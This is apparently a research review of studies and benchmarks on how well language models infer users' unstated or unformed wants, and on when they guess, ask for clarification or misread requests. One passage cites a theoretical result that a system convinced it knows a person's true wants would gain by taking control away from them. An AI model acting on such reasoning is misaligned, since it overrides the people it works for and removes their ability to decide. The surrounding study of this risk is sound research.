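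Players might have asked high prices only because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. The experiment included unfavourable bets, where that motive would work against the effect, and the predicted reversals still occurred 76% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the results either. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students how strongly they preferred the bets they chose. Their preferences were just as strong when they later reversed them. After a related experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen one bet three times and priced the other higher three times. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

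Slovic concludes in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. In one experiment he describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

These results show that people can give opposite answers when asked for the same preference in two ways. They don't quite show that no preference existed beforehand, because people might have a real preference but price it badly. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Slovic points out that this does not make the choice the true preference and the price the mistake. Economists tried for years to make the reversals disappear, and two teams succeeded in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those markets might have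 revealed existing preferences or taught people to have consistent ones.

Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A misreading of wants like these is hard to define. If a player told an assistant to get the better of the two bets and it bought the safer one, it could be right according to the player's choice but wrong according to the prices the player set.

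Other people can't say what they want because they don't know enough. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or a technical explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. It is less clear how long such preferences last. The researchers model them as permanent once formed, but acknowledge that real ones may be less stable.

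### What a capable system can do about it

A defender of the original argument could reply that a capable system can still look for more evidence, ask questions and avoid closing off options. The defender could add that such a system starts with much knowledge about people, which the proofs leave out. These replies answer some of the problems much better than others.

Looking for evidence works best when a want is hidden, as with the page limit. It helps less when a person's behaviour fits several wants, because new observations can separate the explanations only if the system already has some idea of how people make mistakes. If the person hasn't yet formed a want, there is nothing to find, although their past choices may suggest what they will come to like. In a simulated shopping test, Saracay and colleagues gave two models each customer's earlier ratings and found no significant benefit.

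The natural remedy for a hidden want is to ask. The manager knows what she meant, so a question that takes her two minutes can remove nearly all the error. When behaviour fits several wants, asking helps less in theory than one might expect. Christiano's table already includes the person's reply to any question, and the goal is still undetermined. An answer is evidence of a want only if the system assumes that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is fair for a question about the length of a report, but weaker for one about how to run a company.

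Asking questions does little on its own to help people whose wants are not yet formed. Saracay and colleagues simulated shoppers who could form some preferences only after seeing suitable examples or explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped them reach the right item 57% of the time when questions were enough to bring out every preference, and 27.7% of the time when questions were not enough. None of the five models tested volunteered a technical explanation. But each simulated shopper had a correct item from the start, so the test shows how poorly the models guided shoppers to a predetermined preference, and provides little evidence about wants that could develop in more than one way.

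Knowledge about people is the strongest remedy for the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identify. They accept that people constantly judge one another's wants and often agree, and conclude that humans must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system with the same assumptions would reject the theory that the manager hates everything she does. They show that a system can't get these assumptions from observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, which does not show that a model trained on human writing must misread ordinary requests. A model could still pick up assumptions that don't suit the person it works for, because ideas of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person from one occasion to another.

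For a hidden want, the 60%, 30% and 10% come from the same knowledge. That knowledge makes the best guess as good as it can be, but it can't identify the manager who wants a redesign. For an unformed want, it may let a system predict which answer each wording of a question would produce. But the system would still have to choose a wording, and that choice would help decide what the person wants. Slovic quotes advice that survey designers should work "as architects" and not as archaeologists, and an assistant in this position has a similar job.

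The remaining reply, suggested by a reader commenting on Christiano's post, is that when a preference is unclear, a system should protect the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the result is worse. This guards against acting on a wrong theory of the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system is convinced that it knows what a person truly wants and that the person pursues it badly, the system would gain by taking control away from them.

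When a person's wants are hidden, an assistant that keeps options open does less damage but may misread the person more often. If the assistant saves the original report and shortens a copy, a wrong guess might waste 4 minutes of the manager's time instead of 50. At a 40% chance of error, guessing now wastes 1.6 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes a question takes. The ideal assistant therefore guesses instead of asking, and misreads her 40% of the time. If the manager hasn't decided what she wants, though, the shortened copy may be more useful than a question, because she can compare it with the original and see which she prefers.

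## Experiments that give weaker and stronger models the same requests

An experimenter who compares a weaker and a stronger model on the same requests has to know what each person wanted in order to count the mistakes.

Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now several generations old, but they show the problem well. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*, Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 211 participants at the Technical University of Munich continue ten conversations each with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After each message, the model picked the person's purpose from 24 categories, such as tutorial requests or personal advice, and the person said whether it was right. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-4 90%.

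GPT-4 did better in 16 of the 24 categories, but GPT-3.5 often did better in the rarer ones. The evidence for GPT-3.5's advantage is weak because some categories came up only a few times. Participants also saw the model's choice before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

A model can also recognise the category of a request without knowing what the person wants. Bodonhelyi and colleagues had the models rewrite each message to state its purpose. Even when the model had identified the right category, people tended to prefer its answer to their original message over its answer to the rewritten one.

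Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. A wrong answer is not necessarily a misreading of the request, but if misreadings also become more plausible, users will miss more of them, and complaints will fall faster than misreadings do.

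### Separating a request from its wording

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measure consistency, so they don't need to know the right answer. If a model understands a request, its answers should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should change when the person wants something different.

Suppose one person asks how many minutes people usually wait for a bus, and another asks the same about a dentist. Each question comes in two wordings, and the model answers each version twice:

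| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 and 9 | 11 and 17 |
| Dentist | 13 and 19 | 21 and 27 |

The eight answers average 15, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 50. It has three parts:

- **Intent.** The bus answers average 10 and the dentist answers 20, each 5 away from the overall mean. This contributes 5² = 25, or 50% of the variance.
- **Wording.** For each question, the averages for the two wordings lie 4 either side of the question's own average. This contributes 4² = 16, or 32%.
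- **Residual.** Each answer lies 3 away from the average for its version. This contributes 3² = 9, or 18%.

Kunievsky and Evans call these shares intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU), and IS + AS + MU = 1. Their index is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is IS, here 0.50. The second is the part of the explainable variation that comes from intent, IS / (IS + AS), here 0.50 / 0.82 = 0.61. The index is therefore 2 × 0.61 × 0.50 / (0.61 + 0.50), or about 0.55.

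The index needs both numbers because a model's answers may vary little with wording only because they vary little with anything in the request. For example, a second model might have 20% of its variance from intent, 5% from wording and 75% from neither. Its second number would be 0.80, better than the first model's 0.61, but its index would be only 0.32 because its answers hardly depend on the question.

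For the real experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 questions in each of five areas: transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had a blank that could take 12 phrases, which gave 12 intents. To vary the wording, Kunievsky and Evans translated each question through two other languages and back into English. They discarded versions that GPT-4.1 classified as changing the meaning, and kept the ten that differed most from one another. Two people checked 200 of these paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91% did.

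Five open models answered each version 25 times, producing about 1.77 million usable answers. Three were Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size). Two were Gemma models from Google, with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

Intent explained about 20% of the variance in the answers of the two small Llama models and about 50% for the three larger models. When asked how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at various times of day and week, the smallest Llama gave nearly the same spread of answers for every time, so intent explained only 3% of the variance. On a question about waiting times, intent explained 76% of the variance in the largest Llama's answers.

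Wording also affected the larger models' answers more. One question was how many hours a month a mid-sized city's social planning department spends coordinating events. One model gave answers around 40 hours for some wordings and many answers above 100 for others. Wording explained 69% of the variance in its answers.

The gains also flattened out. The index differed only modestly between the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The largest Llama responded most to intent in health and transport, and the larger Gemma did in the other three areas. Google and Meta train their models differently, so size is probably not the only cause.

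Some of the improvement may come from answers becoming less random. When Kunievsky and Evans turned down the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the residual share fell, especially in the smaller models. Getting a different answer to the same request each time is a real problem for the user, but it is not obviously a misreading of what they want.

Consistency does not measure whether the model is right. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained on economic data from 2020, which could consistently give outdated answers about 2023. An agent that builds infinite scrolling whenever someone asks for pagination, however they word it, would also look perfectly consistent, though it misreads the request every time. A model could also raise its intent share by wildly overstating the difference between waiting for a bus and waiting for a dentist. And each question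 states what the person wants to know, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can infer a want the person hasn't stated.

An output can also be wrong when the model has registered the person's purpose correctly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six models on requests that were identical except for an opening passage that set the user's purpose. The researchers could often recover that purpose from the models' internal activity, even when the choice of words revealed little about it. Three of the models nonetheless often failed to act on it. One of them, the small Qwen2.5-3B, did what the user intended 65% of the time, which rose to 98% when the researchers adjusted its internal activity. So a system does not always act on its best reading of a request, and a test that looks only at answers would count this failure as a misunderstanding.

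### Choosing the right intention from a list

Researchers can also use human labels to decide what a person meant. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) turned 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about what a speaker or writer intended. The material includes banking enquiries, maths lessons, propaganda and citations in scientific papers, so only some of it resembles someone giving instructions to an assistant.

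None of the 20 models tested reached 60% on the full set of 12,909 questions. On a hard set of 470, GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%. Seventeen of the 20 scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing, and the estimate for humans was 81.1%.

Some of the best models of early 2026 scored close to or below chance mostly because of how Yin and colleagues chose the hard questions. They kept only questions that every open model had failed on its first run, then sampled from those to balance the subjects. Models can score below chance on questions selected this way even if they can usually recognise intentions.

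Of the 17 models that scored below chance, 11 are the open models that Yin and colleagues used to choose the questions. The largest Llama scored 0% with the options in their original order and between 5% and 6% when they were shuffled. The other six models were not used to choose the questions, but they may tend to pick the same wrong answers. Choosing questions this way also tends to collect ones whose official answer is wrong or debatable.

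The human figure is also an estimate, because no group of people took the test. Yin and colleagues worked it out mainly from how often the original datasets' annotators agreed with one another, and 29 of the 49 datasets had no usable figure. They used the same method to estimate 83.3% for the hard set, but it can't show whether people would also struggle with the particular questions the models got wrong.

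Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, from 38% to 71% on the full set, well above every frontier model. It seems unlikely that such a small model understands people better than all of them, so much of the gain probably came from learning the datasets' conventions, such as how their annotators chose between two similar labels.

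To help separate these explanations, Yin and colleagues also trained the model on every subject except one and then tested it on the missing subject. For conversations that call for empathy, training on every subject had raised the score from 18% to 69%, but training without those conversations raised it by only 1 point. For questions about the coronavirus pandemic, the gain was 15 points without training on that subject and 35 with it. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to subjects it hadn't been trained on, but much of it did not.

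Doubtful labels make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing two models from the same family. These are the average scores on the full set, in per cent:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 27.1 (3B) | 28.4 (8B) | 43.9 (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 38.1 (4B) | 37.7 (8B) | 44.2 (32B) |
| Olmo 3 | 32.6 (7B) | no model tested | 43.3 (32B) |
| Gemma 4 | 40.5 (E2B) | 45.9 (E4B) | 49.4 (31B) |
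| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 (nano) | 44.0 (mini) | 50.7 (full) |
| Gemini 3 | 51.0 (3.1 Flash-Lite) | 55.4 (3 Flash) | 59.7 (3.1 Pro) |
| Claude 4 | 46.6 (Haiku 4.5) | 50.4 (Sonnet 4.6) | 57.3 (Opus 4.7) |

In all seven families, the largest model scores highest, beating the smallest by 6 to 17 points. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the claim that more capable models read intentions better. But the gains are uneven. Doubling the size of the small Qwen model made no difference, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.7% on the hard set while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%. The effect of size also can't be separated from that of model generation, because some families, such as Claude, change version from one column of the table to the next.

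### How an upgrade can create new misreadings

Average scores can hide requests that a new model handles worse than the old one did. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the instructions that developers write when they build products on language models. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 requirements that at least one of three people considered important, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the rest, and automatic checks recorded which requirements the outputs met.

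In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, probably because companies train models to produce summaries and tidy layouts by default. It was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 44.7% overall, about a fifth more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. This fits the view that stronger models are better at filling in what a request leaves out, though the two models come from different companies.

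Yang and colleagues then tested upgrades within two families, using three versions of GPT-4o and three of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most upgrades left behaviour about the same or improved it. But compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce output that was easy to skim. Compliance also varied from prompt to prompt, more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

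Whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends on its default behaviour, and a new model may have different defaults. In the earlier example of "clean up the report", 60% of senders wanted it shortened and 30% wanted the typos fixed. Suppose the old model always fixed typos and the new one always shortens. Among 1,000 senders, misreadings fall from 700 to 400, but the 300 people who wanted their typos fixed, and always got that from the old model, now get the wrong result every time.

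Those 300 people may be the least prepared for the change, because their short messages had worked and they had no reason to write longer ones. Similarly, a developer may have built a whole product around the old default and tested it thoroughly before the upgrade.

Writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial remedy. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. The developer would prevent some misreadings, but the model would also fail to follow some of the stated requirements.

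These figures may count some misses that were not misreadings, because a developer might not have cared about every requirement on the list. A language model proposed many of the requirements, and a requirement stayed on the list if one of three annotators thought it important. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because both were tested against the same list.

### Predicting what a particular person prefers

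*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used 105 models to study which responses individual people prefer, rather than what people prefer on average. A response from a model scoring ten points higher on a benchmark index would be chosen over an otherwise identical one only 53% of the time. This figure understates the full advantage of better models because it excludes any benefit they gain from being more accurate or better formatted. Whether a response with tables appealed to someone depended far more on that person's taste than on what they had asked, and a model can't work out that taste by reading the prompt more carefully.

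*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04, or almost no relationship, with one way of calculating the rankings and 0.43 with another. This difference suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the method, but even with a correlation of 0.43, a model could easily be better on average and worse for a particular user.

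The most recent large test measures whether models can learn such differences from records of a person's daily life. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 42 people log their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, each with four options. Fifty-four models then tried to predict the answers.

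With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing. With the full logs alone, they averaged 47.2%, and none did better than 55.0%. Adding a written profile of the person raised the average by 3.5 points. In the condition with the most information, models also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 73.2%.

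Larger models within a release did better. In the most generous condition, the three GPT-6 models scored 64.5%, 67.0% and 73.2% from smallest to largest, and the three Claude 5.5 models scored 50.0%, 65.1% and 69.5%. Newer generations usually did better too, with GPT-5.4 scoring 62.6% to GPT-5's 58.5%. But some newer models did worse than their predecessors, even though they were better at many other things. Claude Opus fell from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8, before rising to 69.5% in version 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku fell from 62.5% in version 4.5 to 50.0% in version 5.5.

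These results support the premise that more capable models predict people better, but they also show that accuracy depends heavily on the evidence a model is given. Adding the logs raised the average model's score by about 12 points, three times the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Nobody has measured the lowest error rate achievable on this test.

The logs also contained more clues than real ones would. Language models wrote about half of the events, to fill gaps in what people had recorded, and added signs of the person's preferences to them. When Zhang and colleagues removed these events for four of the models, accuracy in the most generous condition fell by 3 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues also treat each person's survey answers as correct. But the gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their own preferences, so even the participants might not match all their earlier answers if they took the survey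 again.

A system that works for someone also needs to estimate how reliable its predictions are, so that it can decide when to ask. *BehaviorBench* (2026) had models predict real people's decisions, including their next trades, from their past behaviour. Frontier models were generally best at predicting which option a person would choose, but some open models were highly competitive with them at predicting amounts and at matching their confidence to their accuracy. A model that is better at predicting people's choices is therefore not necessarily better at judging when to check with them first.

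## Experiments that leave information out of the request

Models predicted people's preferences better when researchers gave them more evidence about each person. Other researchers instead remove a detail from the instructions for a task that a model can already do, then watch whether the model guesses, asks or fails. The deleted detail is part of what the user wanted, so there is little doubt about the right answer. If the model newly fails, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because it could do the task with the full instructions.

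### Deleting one detail, then two

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete requests from three existing tests of AI agents. One task, set in a simulated software company, gives the agent a file of April attendance records and a list of salary rates. The agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings and save them in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". To make the request incomplete, the researchers deleted the words about calculating total earnings. They expect a good agent to ask what calculation to perform, although the second column heading gives a strong hint.

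Another task is to make header cells sky blue, and the full request includes the exact colour code. Without the colour and its code, the request is only to change the header's background colour, and a model can't work out the right code by reasoning.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue", did more harm than deleting it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the office tasks after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may notice when a detail is obviously missing, but that they often respond to a vague phrase by confidently assuming the wrong thing.

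The researchers also let agents question a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted words and answered only questions about them. The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each of two of Anthropic's Claude models completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools.

| | Complete request | One detail deleted | Two details deleted |
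|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, unable to ask | 100 | 60.5 | 38.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5, unable to ask | 87 | 44.7 | 35.5 |
| Opus 4.5's lead | 13 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.5, able to ask | – | 73.7 | 80.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5, able to ask | – | 76.3 | 67.7 |

Opus 4.5, the stronger model, kept its lead when one detail was removed from the request but lost almost all of it when two were removed, as one would expect if both models were approaching the error floor. Asking the user restored 13.2 points for Opus 4.5 when one detail was missing and 41.9 when two were. With two details missing, the gap may be easier to notice, and the user also has more to supply.

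These comparisons use only 38 requests with one deletion and 62 with two, so the final lead of 3.2 points is a difference of two tasks. The two groups also come from different original tasks, which may not be equally hard.

The selection of tasks matters even more. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once in three attempts, which guaranteed Opus 4.5's score of 100%. They did not require Sonnet 4.5 to have completed the tasks. They then ran agents on the incomplete versions and drew half of the final set from those on which the agents always failed. This removes many of the gaps that a strong model could have filled, which helps shrink its lead. The size of the fall in scores therefore can't show how often ordinary users leave out something crucial.

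Counting the best of three attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes guessing look more successful than it is. A model with an independent 40% chance of guessing right on each attempt would pass 78% of the time. A user would usually see only one attempt.

Success depended heavily on the kind of detail left out. When the missing detail was background, such as the meaning of a term, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11 of 12 requests. When it was a rule or a threshold, the model succeeded on 37%. A model can use general knowledge to fill in the meaning of a term, but not to work out which cut-off a particular user had in mind.

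### Reports that answer a different question

A long research report can be accurate and still miss what the reader needed, which makes the failure harder to spot than a failed spreadsheet task. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations.

To learn what people leave out, Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use such an agent for two weeks and rewrite any query that brought an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. The first query had lacked limits of scope, such as a place or a population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen's team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks.

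One query asked about the advantages and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query didn't mention tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood or bleed in the lungs. The answer's score, which measures how well it covers what the original query asked for, fell from 0.83 to 0.42. On another query, about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema, deleting the severity didn't lower the score because the answer discussed severe cases anyway.

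The share of citations that supported the claims next to them did not change significantly, even when the researchers removed as much information from the request as they could. A reader who checked the sources would find them about as sound as before and might not realise that the report had answered a different question.

The agents mostly gave no sign of noticing that information was missing. On the vaguest queries, they answered without mentioning any ambiguity in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those answers often lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because agents mainly notice when something important is missing.

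Wen and colleagues also report that agents scoring higher on complete queries generally lost more when information was missing. This is weak evidence against the view that capability reduces misreading, partly because the study covers only three agents. The two that usually scored higher, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are small models trained specifically for research tasks, and the third is GPT-5.4 with search tools. High scores partly reflect that training, so they are a poor measure of general capability.

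The pattern also depends on how one measures the loss. On the benchmark with the largest falls, Tongyi DeepResearch dropped from 0.84 to 0.33 and GPT-5.4 from 0.61 to 0.22. Tongyi DeepResearch lost more points, but GPT-5.4 lost a larger share of its starting score (65%, compared with 60%). On a second benchmark, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on complete queries and lost the fewest points.

GPT-5.4 also asked for clarification most often, in 13% to 18% of runs on the vaguest queries, while the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. Nobody was there to reply, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask got no credit for it.

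### Whether models ask

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate the two with 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most of the ten models correctly said yes for 60% to 80% of them. But the models rarely asked for clarification when they were just given the questions to answer, and even the Claude models, which asked the most, did so about 5% of the time at best.

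This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that uses that label often will catch many ambiguous questions even if it is poor at telling them from clear ones. A reply that named all three actresses would also have served the user well, but the study had no separate category for such replies. The models are also old, with OpenAI's ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The result still shows that the absence of a clarifying question is poor evidence that a model failed to detect an ambiguity.

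*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical test, using coding agents. GPT-4o shortened 500 real reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. Each agent received either a full report or a shortened one and could ask questions. A good agent would ask questions only about the shortened reports.

Whether the newer model did better depended on how firmly the prompt encouraged questions. When the prompt only said that questions were allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports, and the older Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask on 81%. When the researchers used a slightly firmer prompt, telling the agents to check carefully that they had everything they needed, the older model missed only 9% while the newer one still missed 42%. The older model asked more needless questions under this prompt, but its overall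 accuracy was higher, at 84% against 74%. With the strongest encouragement, the newer model led again.

Models that were good at coding were not always good at asking for missing information. Qwen 3 Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solves problems of this kind about as well as Sonnet 4 when they include all the necessary information. In this test it never asked a question, even when told that asking was critical to success.

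In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only for what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away, and needed six on average to get about as much information as Sonnet 4 got from four.

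Companies' models also differ in how readily they ask questions. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in anywhere from none to half of its attempts. A language model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessarily in 38% of the attempts in which it asked, and that the two Gemini models asked too little in 27% to 31%.

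Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a mistake. When it could ask questions, its success rate on a set of software repairs rose from 69% to 91%, the largest gain of any model tested on them.

How often a model asks questions also depends on its instructions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and did less well. A difference in how often two models ask may therefore reflect their default settings more than their ability to notice missing information.

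The newest models still rarely ask users questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who have different habits and leave some of their requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

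People are also an imperfect standard for when to ask for clarification. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied pairs of people building structures in Minecraft, with one giving instructions and the other placing blocks. When an instruction contained an ambiguous phrase like "the same thing on the other side", the builders almost never asked what it meant. They placed some blocks and waited for a correction. They did ask about the purpose of the task, for example whether a pattern would repeat. Language models given the same conversations asked more than the builders did about ambiguous phrases and less about the task. Acting first does little harm when the other person can object at once, but an agent may work alone for hours.

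### Why a settled reading gives no sign of doubt

Some systems decide whether to ask a clarifying question by having a model attempt the same request several times. If the resulting programs behave differently, the request was probably unclear, and the system asks the user which behaviour they want. If the programs all behave the same way, the system proceeds without asking.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show how this fails. One task in a standard set of programming problems asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's hidden tests expect the largest whole number. Because the programs all agreed, there was no disagreement to trigger a question. Richter and Papadakis call this *detrimental semantic collapse*,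 meaning that repeated attempts converge on a single wrong interpretation.

Three models each attempted every task ten times. In one set of problems, between 10% and 16% of the original tasks ended in a wrong collapse, compared with between 23% and 55% of the versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. But on a set of harder competition problems, removing information made almost no difference.

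Ten matching answers are only weak evidence that a model always interprets a request the same way. If it chose a different interpretation 26% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.74^10) that all ten answers matched. It would take about 300 matching answers to be 95% confident that other interpretations turn up less than 1% of the time.

Even 300 attempts would show only how consistent the model is. If a model always responds to "clean up the report" by shortening it, its attempts will all agree, so it would never ask for clarification, even when the sender wanted something else.

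Greater capability may make this signal weaker. After 25 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 had stuck to a single interpretation on more of the altered problems than GPT-4.1 mini or the smaller Qwen3 32B, in all three kinds of alteration. Some of those interpretations were correct, so the consistency is partly a strength. But a more consistent model will show fewer signs of doubt even if it is no better at inferring what users want.

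Questions based on these disagreements can also fail to reveal what the model misunderstood. When Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1 mini question a simulated user whenever its programs differed, its success rate on the ambiguous problems rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% it reached on the original problems. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists and never discover that it has misunderstood the whole task.

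### When the missing details arrive later

People often supply missing details as a conversation goes on, so a model could start with a poor guess and correct it. By the end, it would have all the information it needs.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. If the melting comes last, the model may already have answered three hours. It then has to subtract the eight snowballs that melt each hour, leaving a gain of twelve, and change its answer to five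 hours.

Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received the same pieces together in one message, so the rewording does not explain the drop. In their best conversations, the models did only somewhat worse than when they received the full instructions at once, but the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled.

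The stronger models lost about as much performance as the weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 37%. The two models trained to reason at length before answering did no better. Laban and colleagues trace much of the problem to models that give a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes when the user corrects them. These models misread the user even after the user has said everything necessary.

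Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested later models, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. On some programming tasks it was only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same test on five models, old and new. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, while the score of GPT-4o, from 2024, fell by 0.193. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering and likewise found that a highly capable model can lose its whole advantage when the request comes in pieces.

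Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies cause the problem. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", so that the model saw only what the user had said. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose sharply in tasks where the model had to issue commands to software and fell sharply in programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Early assumptions therefore explain some of the loss, but removing them does not fix it.

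### What greater capability could fix

More capable models could get much better at using details that users provide late, because by then the models have all the information they need. The improvement since 2025 suggests that this is happening slowly.

Models could also get much better at noticing missing information and asking about it. *From Questions to Decisions* gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some facts missing. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Their questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan. They also uncovered 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference, so the models were only slightly more likely to ask about the facts that mattered.

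That weakness looks fixable, since any model could have got the answers by asking the right questions. Madge and colleagues found that more reasoning led models to ask more questions and more relevant ones. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions suggests that training may matter more than general ability. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for questions that recover missing information. Without such a reward, the paper argues, models end up asking safe, generic questions that reveal little.

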